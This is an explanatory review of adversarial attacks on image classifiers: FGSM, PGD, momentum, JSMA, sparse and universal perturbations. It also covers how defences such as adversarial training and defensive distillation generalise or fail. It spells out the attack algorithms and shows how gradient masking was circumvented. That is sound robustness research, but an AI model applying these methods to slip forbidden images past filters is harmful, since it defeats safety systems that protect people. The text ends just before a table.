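# Momentum, saliency-map and universal adversarial attacks on image classifiers, and how far defences carry over between them

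## What an adversarial perturbation is, and what it means for a defence to generalise

An image classifier, today nearly always a neural network, takes in the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. An adversarial perturbation is a small, deliberate change to the pixels that makes the classifier return a wrong label, though a person would still name the altered picture correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in neural networks in 2013. Attacks and defences both multiplied quickly afterwards, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most papers proposing a defence soon turned out to be wrong.

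Momentum attacks build a perturbation by adding up gradients over many steps. Saliency-map attacks change only the few pixels that most affect the class scores. A universal perturbation is one fixed pattern that makes a classifier mislabel most images it is added to. A defence designed against one of these attacks may or may not work against the others, and much of the difficulty in judging this is deciding what counts as working.

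Adversarial attacks matter for security, since somebody may want a filter to pass a forbidden picture or a car to misread a sign. They can also test a system for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it.

### From pixels to a loss

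For $m$ classes the network computes $m$ real numbers, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_m$, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The predicted label $f(x)$ for an image $x$ is the class with the largest probability, and therefore the largest logit. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, $J(x,y) = -\log p_y$, which measures how wrong a prediction is. Here $y$ is the true label and $p_y$ is the probability the classifier assigns to it. The loss is near zero when $p_y$ is near one, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

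Suppose a network distinguishes cats, dogs and foxes, and is given a picture of a cat. The numbers below are invented, but a real network does the same arithmetic.

| | Cat | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits, original picture | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Probabilities, original picture | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Logits, perturbed picture | 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Probabilities, perturbed picture | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.13 |

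The loss rises from 0.42 to 1.05 and the label flips to "dog". Most attacks work by raising this loss, using the gradient $\nabla_x J$, which gives, for every pixel, how fast the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The attacker uses the same calculus as training, but adjusts the picture instead of the network's parameters.

### Norms, budgets and access

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three widely used measures of how small a perturbation is. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels changed, the ℓ2 norm is the perturbation's Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. In a four-pixel grey image, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, shifting every pixel by 0.03 gives an ℓ0 norm of 4, an ℓ2 norm of 0.06 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.03. Turning one black pixel white gives a value of 1 for all three norms. Carlini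 and Wagner concede that none of these measures matches human perception exactly.

The budget ε is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation, and its value means little without the norm and pixel scale. An ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale of ordinary image files is the same as 8/255, or about 0.031, on the 0–1 scale.

Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and every parameter, and can therefore compute gradients. A black-box attacker may only be able to submit images and see the resulting probabilities or labels, or may only have similar training data. Even without queries, a black-box attacker can build a perturbation on their own network and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works against the target network. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming by default that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. They take this rule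 from cryptography, where a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except a replaceable secret such as a key.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce one label chosen beforehand. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the saliency-map attack JSMA, also lists the weaker goal of lowering the network's confidence.

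### Three gradient attacks, and training against them

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as linear near the image:

$$J(x+\delta, y) \approx J(x,y) + \delta \cdot \nabla_x J(x,y)$$

If no entry of the perturbation δ may exceed ε in size, the right-hand side is largest when every entry uses the full ε and takes the sign of the matching gradient entry. The attack is therefore a single step:

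$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y))$$

For a linear classifier this is exactly the worst ℓ∞ perturbation. On a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% with ε = 0.25 on the 0–1 scale. Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why such small changes have such a large effect. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the score moves by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels while the ℓ∞ norm stays the same. For a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 values, $m = 0.01$ and ε = 8/255 move the score by about 0.96, nearly all of the cat's lead over the dog in the table above.

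A deep network is only roughly linear, so recomputing the gradient along the way helps. The iterated form, I-FGSM, appears in Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, as the "basic iterative method":

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big)$$

Clipping moves any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back to that limit. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel by 1 per step on a scale of 0 to 255, and their rule for the number of steps gives ten when ε is 8. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the target label and the plus sign with a minus, so that each step makes the target more likely.

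Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, starts from a random point within the budget:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big)$$

Here $\Pi_{\varepsilon}$ projects onto the nearest point within the budget. For the ℓ∞ norm, this projection is the same clipping as before, so PGD differs from I-FGSM only in its random start, which lets an attacker run it many times and keep the best result.

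The same paper gave adversarial training its standard objective. With θ for the network's parameters, it is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation and the trainer solves the outer minimisation. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and then updates the parameters on the perturbed versions. By a classical theorem, this update lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss still fell steadily.

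If training drives the objective low enough, the resulting guarantee covers every allowed perturbation, regardless of which algorithm finds it.

### Fooling rate and robust accuracy

Papers on per-image attacks, which compute a new perturbation for each image, mostly report robust accuracy, the share of test images still classified correctly under a stated attack and budget. Papers on universal perturbations mostly report the fooling rate. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) defines this as the share of images whose predicted label changes when the perturbation is added, regardless of the true label. A later survey, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), uses the same definition.

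The fooling rate is the share of predicted labels that a perturbation changes, whether or not they were correct, so it does not determine robust accuracy. For example, a network might classify 80 of 100 images correctly before a perturbation changes 50 of its labels, a fooling rate of 50%. If all 50 changes replace correct labels, accuracy drops to 30%. If 20 changes correct the network's 20 mistakes and the other 30 replace correct labels, accuracy is 70%. Anything in between is also possible. A network that labels every image "cat" has a fooling rate of zero, however inaccurate it is.

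Even papers on per-image attacks differ in what they count as a success. Carlini and colleagues note that some count an attack as successful only if the model classified the original image correctly, while others accept any change of label.

### Four senses of generalising

A defence may be said to generalise if it also works against another attack algorithm under the same norm and budget. Early defences failed even at this. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, using one-step perturbations, and it learned to resist only the one-step attack. Its accuracy against that attack was 74.5% at an ℓ∞ budget of 8. Such a network scored 3.0% against the iterated version at the same budget, compared with 1.8% for an undefended network.

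A claim that a defence generalises may instead be about another norm. On images with 3,072 values, a guarantee for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers all ℓ2 perturbations only up to length 0.031, although the ℓ∞ set contains some of ℓ2 length up to 1.74. Robustness to longer ℓ2 perturbations has to be tested by experiment. Mądry and colleagues reported ℓ2 robustness on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, where their ℓ∞-trained network kept quite good accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. They measured this with PGD, however, and a stronger ℓ2 attack could lower the figure.

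Generalising to larger perturbation budgets is even harder. Kurakin and colleagues found that a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that ε, so they drew a new value at random for each training image. Mądry's MNIST network, trained at ε = 0.3, stayed robust at smaller budgets but lost accuracy sharply soon after 0.3. No classifier can withstand an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, because that attacker can turn any image uniformly grey.

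If a defence has a stated norm and budget, Carlini and colleagues consider an attack that succeeds outside those limits useful to know about, but they do not count it as breaking the defence.

The most demanding sense is robustness to an adaptive attack. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how the defence works and restricted only by the stated norm, budget and access. Such attacks matter because of gradient masking, where gradients are too small or misleading to guide an attack even though adversarial images exist nearby. An off-the-shelf attack then fails, which makes the defence look strong. Testing robustness to adaptive attacks is difficult even for researchers who try to do it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues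 (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences whose creators had tried adaptive attacks.

### What a worst-case guarantee covers

Some generalisation follows from logic alone. Let $A(\varepsilon)$ be the true worst-case accuracy of a network, the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. If an attack assigns each image a perturbation within that budget, the network still classifies all of those images correctly, so its accuracy under the attack is at least $A(\varepsilon)$.

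A universal perturbation fits the description, with the same δ for every image. So does a momentum attack such as MI-FGSM. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) uses $T$ steps that each move a pixel by at most $\varepsilon/T$, so the total cannot exceed ε. Momentum changes the direction of the steps but not this limit. The argument also covers transferred attacks, because it does not depend on which model was used to compute the perturbation. Images that count towards $A(\varepsilon)$ keep their correct label with and without the perturbation, so the fooling rate, which is the fraction of labels that change, is at most $1 - A(\varepsilon)$.

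Resistance to a universal perturbation does not imply resistance to per-image attacks, which have far more freedom. The argument from per-image resistance to universal resistance also requires the same network, images, norm and budget on both sides, and published figures often differ in these respects. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 10 out of 255 for their universal perturbations. Mądry and colleagues trained their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, at a budget of 8. Even if the image collections were the same, a guarantee at 8 would not cover a perturbation of 10.

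JSMA falls outside an ℓ∞ guarantee. In the MNIST experiments of Papernot and colleagues, it changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784, but it raised each chosen pixel by 1 on a 0–1 scale, enough to turn black to white. That perturbation is small in ℓ0 but large in ℓ∞, far beyond a budget of 0.3. The guarantee therefore leaves open whether the network resists JSMA, though it would cover a saliency-map attack that never changed a pixel by more than ε.

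In practice, nobody knows $A(\varepsilon)$ for a large network, because computing it exactly is usually intractable. Proof methods can bound it from below, but according to Carlini and colleagues, in 2019 these methods certified only small budgets on ImageNet, and only for the particular images examined. Attacks, including PGD, bound it from above. On Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. On MNIST, increasing PGD from 40 steps and one start to 100 steps and 20 starts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%. These 2017 results show how much the estimate can change with the attack while the network stays the same.

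Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think PGD comes close to finding the worst perturbation. They restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. They therefore conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better, though they acknowledged that there might be isolated, much worse perturbations that such attacks would miss.

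Accuracy under a universal or momentum attack can be lower than under PGD for the same network and budget, in which case the PGD figure overestimates robust accuracy. Possible causes include a weak implementation of PGD and gradient masking. In *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) gave the risk of weak implementations as a reason for publishing shared attack code. *Obfuscated Gradients* recommends running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that does best on it. If one attack succeeds on half the images and a second succeeds on the other half, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but the correct upper bound is zero.

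## Saliency-map attacks, from 2015

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how much it affects a network's prediction. Researchers first used such maps to visualise what a network responds to. Papernot and colleagues used them in the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), a targeted attack designed to make the network predict a chosen class $t$ by changing as few pixels as possible.

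### How JSMA chooses its pixels

JSMA starts from the forward derivative, the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every pixel. Mathematicians call such a matrix a Jacobian. FGSM and PGD differentiate a loss, which folds all the class scores into one number, whereas the forward derivative keeps the classes apart. For pixel $i$, two quantities matter, the effect on the target's logit and the summed effect on all the other logits:

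$$a_i = \frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad b_i = \sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

The saliency score for brightening the pixel is

$$S_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_i < 0 \text{ or } b_i > 0 \\ a_i\,|b_i| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first condition rejects pixels that would lower the target's logit, and the second rejects pixels that would raise the sum of the others. Suppose the attacker wants the network from the earlier example to label the cat picture "dog". With invented derivatives for three pixels, the scores are:

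| Pixel | Dog (target) | Cat | Fox | Cat + fox | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.05 |
| C | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 | −0.6 | 0 |

Pixel B raises the dog's logit most, but pixel A has the highest saliency score because it also lowers the other classes' logits. Pixel C scores zero because its target derivative is negative.

In practice very few single pixels pass both conditions, so JSMA scores pairs. It adds the two pixels' derivatives before applying the conditions, so one pixel can make up for the other's failure to meet a condition. Papernot and colleagues give the example of two pixels with derivatives (5, 0.1) and (−0.5, −6). Each fails alone, but together they have (4.5, −5.9) and a score of 26.55. In the table above, A and B make the best pair, with a score of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

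JSMA then adds a fixed amount θ to both pixels. Papernot and colleagues chose the full step from black to white, θ = 1, because smaller steps ended up changing more pixels. JSMA then removes the two pixels from the search, recomputes the derivatives on the altered picture, and repeats. It stops when the network outputs the target class, when no pixels are left, or when the number of changed pixels reaches a cap. It never undoes a change, even if later changes make it unnecessary. A variant reverses both inequalities and darkens pixels instead.

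### Logits or probabilities

The same recipe works on softmax probabilities, but it picks different pixels. Probabilities sum to one, so their derivatives sum to zero:

$$\sum_{j \neq t} \frac{\partial p_j}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i}$$

The two conditions therefore become one, and the score of any pixel that raises the target's probability is $(\partial p_t/\partial x_i)^2$, so the other classes add no information. The best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which makes searching through pairs unnecessary.

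In the example, the cat, dog and fox start with probabilities 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x_i} = p_t\Big(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_j p_j \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}\Big)$$

which is 0.081 for A, 0.108 for B and 0.059 for C. The squared scores are 0.0065, 0.0116 and 0.0035, so B now beats A. Even C gets a positive score, since brightening it hurts the cat far more than the dog.

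Papernot and colleagues computed JSMA's saliency maps from logits, because softmax produces extreme derivatives that made the maps less accurate. Later accounts of this choice disagree. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) credits Carlini and Wagner with the switch to probabilities, while *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2018) credits Carlini and Wagner with the switch to logits. According to Carlini and Wagner, Papernot and colleagues used logits at first and changed to probabilities when they attacked networks trained with defensive distillation.

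Using logits also has a weakness, which Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) describe in *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*. The sum $b_i$ gives every non-target class equal weight, even classes whose probability is already zero, so brightening a pixel that passes both conditions can still make the target less likely. For example, a pixel with derivatives of 0.1 for the dog, 0.5 for the cat and −1.0 for the fox scores 0.05, as much as B, but brightening it lowers the dog's probability. Their weighted version multiplies each non-target derivative by that class's probability, which would reject this pixel. A second version also favours pixels with more room left to brighten. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, both versions ran faster than JSMA and changed fewer pixels.

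### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues attacked an undefended LeNet, a small convolutional network for reading digits. They took 10,000 images from each of the training, validation and test sets and tried to make the network read each image as each of the nine wrong digits, 270,000 attempts in all. Each attempt could change at most 14.5% of the pixels, two per round for up to 56 rounds. JSMA reached the target in 97.10% of attempts. Successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average; the average over all attempts was 4.44%. Darkening pixels succeeded less often, in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

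The changes were visible but usually left the digit readable. In a study with 349 online participants, people named the right digit for 95.3% of unaltered images and about 90% of images with up to 14.29% of their pixels changed. Above that level, the share dropped to 71%. The altered images also had consistently larger differences between neighbouring pixels than the originals, which suggested a way to detect them. Papernot and colleagues warned, however, that this might not hold for other data.

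### The cost of searching pairs

JSMA scores every pair of values in an image in each round, and an image with $n$ values has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. A 784-pixel MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs, and an attack on MNIST took less than a second. A CIFAR-10 picture has about 4.7 million pairs, since JSMA treats the three colour values of a pixel separately. The ImageNet network that Carlini and Wagner attacked takes 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, which makes roughly 36 billion pairs per round.

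Carlini and Wagner's own ℓ0 attack avoids the pair search by working in the opposite direction. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), it first lets every pixel change and looks for a small ℓ2 perturbation. It then freezes the pixel that contributes least and repeats the search on the remaining pixels until the ℓ2 attack fails. This method works on ImageNet and changes fewer pixels than JSMA, but on small images it is about 20 times slower.

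### Dropping the target and the direction

The original attack needs a target class and a decision to brighten or darken pixels. Wiyatno and Xu removed both requirements in the maximal variant, M-JSMA, which scores every pair of pixels against every class, including the true one. It then changes the best-scoring pair to raise the classifier's output for that class if the class is wrong, or lower it if the class is the true one. M-JSMA records earlier changes to keep pixels from going back and forth, and it stops as soon as the label is wrong.

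Wiyatno and Xu attacked undefended networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), using every test image that the networks classified correctly. They also ran a gentler version of the attack that changed pixel values in steps of 0.1 and by at most 0.5 in total.

| Data and step | Success | Mean values changed | Mean ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, full step | 100% | 14.9 | 3.04 |
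| MNIST, steps of 0.1 | 98.2% | 31.5 | 1.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST, full step | 99.9% | 18.7 | 3.42 |
| Fashion-MNIST, steps of 0.1 | 99.5% | 30.3 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-10, full step | 99.9% | 17.4 | 2.16 |
| CIFAR-10, steps of 0.1 | 98.4% | 23.3 | 0.54 |

The MNIST figure of 14.9 pixels is 1.9% of the image, but it is not directly comparable with the original 4.02%, which averages over all nine targets, easy and hard. Even when the comparison uses the easiest target for each image, it is unclear how much M-JSMA improves on JSMA. Wiyatno and Xu wrote in 2018 that M-JSMA changed about as many pixels as the brightening version of JSMA. The 2019 review repeats their M-JSMA figures but gives 34.8 pixels for JSMA on MNIST, more than twice the M-JSMA figure.

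### Sparse attacks after JSMA

Later researchers mostly stopped scoring pairs of pixels. PGD0, from 2019, takes an ordinary gradient step on all pixels and then keeps only as many changes as the budget allows. Sparse-RS, from 2022, swaps random pixels in and out of the perturbation without using gradients, and keeps a swap only if the loss improves.

In *Sparse-PGD*, Zhong and Liu (2024) write the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $p$ holds the size of each change and the mask $m$ is 1 for the chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. The attack updates $p$ with gradient steps, as in PGD. A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so the attack updates a continuous score for each pixel and sets the mask to 1 for the $k$ pixels with the highest scores. If the mask stays the same for three rounds without success, the attack draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu combined two versions of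 Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS into a test called sparse-AutoAttack, which counts an image as broken if any of the three succeeds.

They allowed 20 changed pixels out of 1,024 on CIFAR-10. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent for four of their networks. The last two used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an extra loss term.

| Training | No attack | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD (projected) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
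|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Against ℓ∞ attacks, ε = 8/255 | 84.6 | 21.4 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Against PGD0 | 90.0 | 61.1 | 27.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Against Sparse-PGD | 89.8 | 86.1 | 84.6 | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks gave little protection against large changes to a few pixels. Training against PGD0 mainly made the network robust to PGD0 itself. The last network did much better, but it also appeared more robust to the attack used in its training than to random search.

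Even 61.7% overstates this network's robust accuracy. Zhong and Liu also attacked it with two 3 × 3 patches, and its accuracy fell to 46.7%. Two such patches cover at most 18 pixels, within the 20-pixel budget, so the true robust accuracy at 20 pixels cannot exceed 46.7%. Zhong and Liu instead present the result as a failure to generalise to an unfamiliar kind of perturbation. The gap is wider on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where a network trained against Sparse-PGD scored 61.2% under sparse-AutoAttack with 200 pixels and 10.0% against two 10 × 10 patches. Those patches also cover at most 200 pixels, so sparse-AutoAttack missed many successful perturbations within its budget.

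Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, look for the smallest number of changes instead of fixing a budget. They replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a gradient:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With σ set to 0.001, σ-zero counts a change of 0.5 as 0.996 of a changed value and a change of 0.01 as only 0.09. After each step, the attack sets the smallest changes to zero, using a threshold that rises when the network misclassifies the image and falls when it does not. On one robust CIFAR-10 network, the median perturbation changed 11 of 3,072 colour values, against 16 for the next-best attack. σ-zero also did better than attacks with a fixed budget in 17 of 18 comparisons.

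That ranking depends on the set-up. Cinà and colleagues counted colour values and allowed most attacks 1,000 steps. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) counts whole pixels and allows 10,000 steps. With a budget of 20 pixels, σ-zero reduced the accuracy of nine robust CIFAR-10 networks to 19–37%, and sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to 5–14%.

The same November 2026 paper introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), which starts from random pixels and tries swapping in others drawn loosely from a gradient ranking. It sets the new pixels' values from the gradient's sign and keeps a swap only if the measured loss improves. In 17 of 18 main settings, GRS beat the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble or came within one percentage point of it, using less than half of the ensemble's maximum computation. When GRS accepted every swap, it failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more images.

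### Whether JSMA is still a useful test

The measurements behind GRS help explain why JSMA's approach is weak. Let the margin be the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. If an attack changes one pixel by $v$ and $g$ is the margin's gradient at that pixel, the real change in the margin satisfies

$$|\Delta m - g \cdot v| \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

where $C$ is the number of colour channels and λ bounds how fast the gradient changes as the pixel does. For a small $v$ the error would shrink, but JSMA moves pixels all the way to white. On two robust ImageNet networks, the pixels in the top 0.1% of the gradient ranking should have lowered the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average. Changing them actually raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. JSMA's score differs from this ranking, but it relies on the same kind of linear prediction, always takes the top choice and never checks whether the change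 helped.

GreedyPixel, a newer attack that also changes pixels in order of saliency but never revises that order, left robust accuracies of 48–69% on the nine CIFAR-10 networks, against 3–12% for GRS. JSMA recomputes its map after every pair and may do better, but these papers don't show whether it does, because none of the main comparisons for Sparse-PGD, σ-zero or GRS includes it. *SegPAR* (2026), which extends sparse attacks to networks that label every pixel of a scene, lists JSMA among the early methods. *USAD* (2026), a method for detecting adversarial images, uses Sparse-PGD with 10 to 100 pixels as its sparse test. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) presents another sparse attack, which builds perturbations from single values, whole pixels or groups of pixels.

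JSMA is still a quick first check on small images, and any misclassification it causes is a real failure of the network. But a network may withstand JSMA only because the attack is weak. Anyone claiming robustness to sparse changes should at least test against sparse-AutoAttack or GRS, and against patches that fit within the same pixel budget.

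## Defensive distillation and the scale of the logits, from 2015

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, who also invented JSMA, proposed defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). The method trains a network on the probabilities that another network outputs. It cut JSMA's success rate on MNIST from 95.89% to 0.45%, but it did not make networks robust. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner attacked networks trained this way and succeeded every time. Earlier attacks had failed because distillation made the logits so large that the gradients these attacks relied on were rounded to zero.

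### How defensive distillation works

Hinton and colleagues had introduced distillation to compress networks, by training a small network to reproduce the probabilities of a large one. Their method divides the logits by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. The cat picture's probabilities of 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10 become 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at $T = 20$.

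Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size:

1. Train the first network on the ordinary labels, with the softmax at temperature $T$.
2. Run it on the training images and record its probabilities, called soft labels.
3. Train the second network on the soft labels, also at temperature $T$.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and classify new images with the second network.

A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, it might assign 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "1". Papernot and colleagues expected such labels to keep the second network from becoming overconfident. They also proved that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every derivative of the probabilities. They argued that training at a high temperature would build this low sensitivity into the network's weights, and that it would remain after step 4.

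However, a network trained at $T = 100$ can give confident answers during training only if its logits grow about a hundredfold, and step 4 then removes the division by $T$ that offset this growth. Papernot and colleagues presented their argument as an intuition that needed further formal analysis. They also acknowledged that a perfectly trained second network would copy the first, so any benefit had to come from imperfect training.

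### The first results

Papernot and colleagues tested the defence with JSMA, allowing it to change at most 112 values per image. They took 100 test images from each dataset and tried to make the network assign each one to each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network. The table gives the percentage that succeeded.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89 | 87.89 |
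| Distillation, T = 1 | 91 | 92.78 |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67 | 67 |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34 | 18.23 |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45 | 5.11 |

Soft labels alone, at $T = 1$, made little difference on MNIST and did not help on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of the apparent protection came from raising the temperature. This also seemed to have almost no downside, since accuracy on unperturbed images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points.

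The number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient size below $10^{-40}$ rose from 8 of 10,000 without distillation to 7,908 at $T = 100$. Papernot and colleagues read this as lower sensitivity to the input, but they had computed in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about $10^{-38}$ and has no positive number smaller than about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$. JSMA therefore had almost no usable gradient information for most images.

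A second attack, FGSM, seemed to confirm the defence, though it also relies on gradients. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that FGSM's success rate on MNIST, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, fell from 88.03% to under 1.5% at $T = 100$.

### Why large logits hide the gradient

Let $s$ be the logit scale, a factor that multiplies every logit inside the loss, so that $s = 1/T$. Running a network at $T = 1$ after training it at $T = 100$ makes the scale 100 times larger than it was in training. The cross-entropy becomes

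$$J = -s z_y + \log \sum_j e^{s z_j}$$

and its gradient with respect to the logits is

$$\nabla_z J = s\,(p - y)$$

Here $p$ is the vector of probabilities at scale $s$, and $y$ is the one-hot label, with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is $s\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\nabla_x z_i$. It is zero when $p$ equals $y$, which happens when the network assigns probability 1 to the true class.

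Take two classes, with the true class ahead by 2 in unscaled logits. The wrong class then has probability $1/(1+e^{2s})$.

| Logit scale | Probability of wrong class | Exact gradient (true, wrong) | Gradient in 32-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | −0.119, 0.119 | −0.119, 0.119 |
| 10 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | −2.1 × 10⁻⁸, 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0, 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 100 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵, 1.4 × 10⁻⁸⁵ | 0, 0 |

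Rounding turns the two entries into zero at different scales. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart, so at $s = 10$ the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 and its entry becomes zero. The wrong class's entry stays nonzero because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more finely near zero. An attack at this scale still pushes the wrong class's logit up but no longer pushes the true class's logit down. From about $s = 52$ the wrong class's probability also rounds to zero, so both entries are zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM leaves the picture unchanged and PGD stays at its random starting point.

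Scaling up the logits is a very simple form of gradient masking and does not make the classifier more robust. Multiplying them all by the same positive number preserves their order, so every image, perturbed or not, keeps its label.

Unlike scaling the logits, a loss weight (a positive constant $c$ that multiplies the whole loss) does not change the steps that FGSM and PGD take, apart from rounding. The gradient becomes $c\,\nabla_x J$, so every entry keeps its sign and dividing by the length gives the same direction. A very small $c$ can round entries to zero, and no $c$ can restore an entry that is already zero.

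With three or more classes, the logit scale also changes the gradient's direction, even in exact arithmetic. For the cat picture, "dog" has 71% of the probability assigned to wrong classes at $s = 1$ and 99.99% at $s = 10$, so "fox" has almost no effect on the attack at the larger scale.

### How Carlini and Wagner broke the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, began by repairing JSMA. The absolute values of the logits for an MNIST image summed to 5.8 on average on an ordinary network and 482 on one distilled at $T = 100$. Their modified attack divided the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which made the gradients usable again, and ranked single pixels by their effect on the resulting probabilities. Against the distilled network, it reached its target on 96.4% of images and changed 36.4 pixels on average, compared with 86%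 and 45 pixels on an ordinary network. Carlini and Wagner noted that this comparison is slightly unfair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

Their longer paper of the same year, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoided the softmax altogether. For a target class $t$, the attack looks for a small perturbation that also makes the following loss small:

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

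With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero once the target's logit reaches the largest of the other logits. Until then, its gradient is −1 with respect to the target's logit and +1 with respect to the largest other logit, however large the logits are. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies this loss by 100, which has the same effect as increasing its weight 100-fold. The attack already searches for the best weighting of the loss against the size of the perturbation, so the extra factor makes little difference.

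The attack has a version for each of the three norms, and all three succeeded on 100% of images. The table compares the average perturbation needed to reach a random target class.

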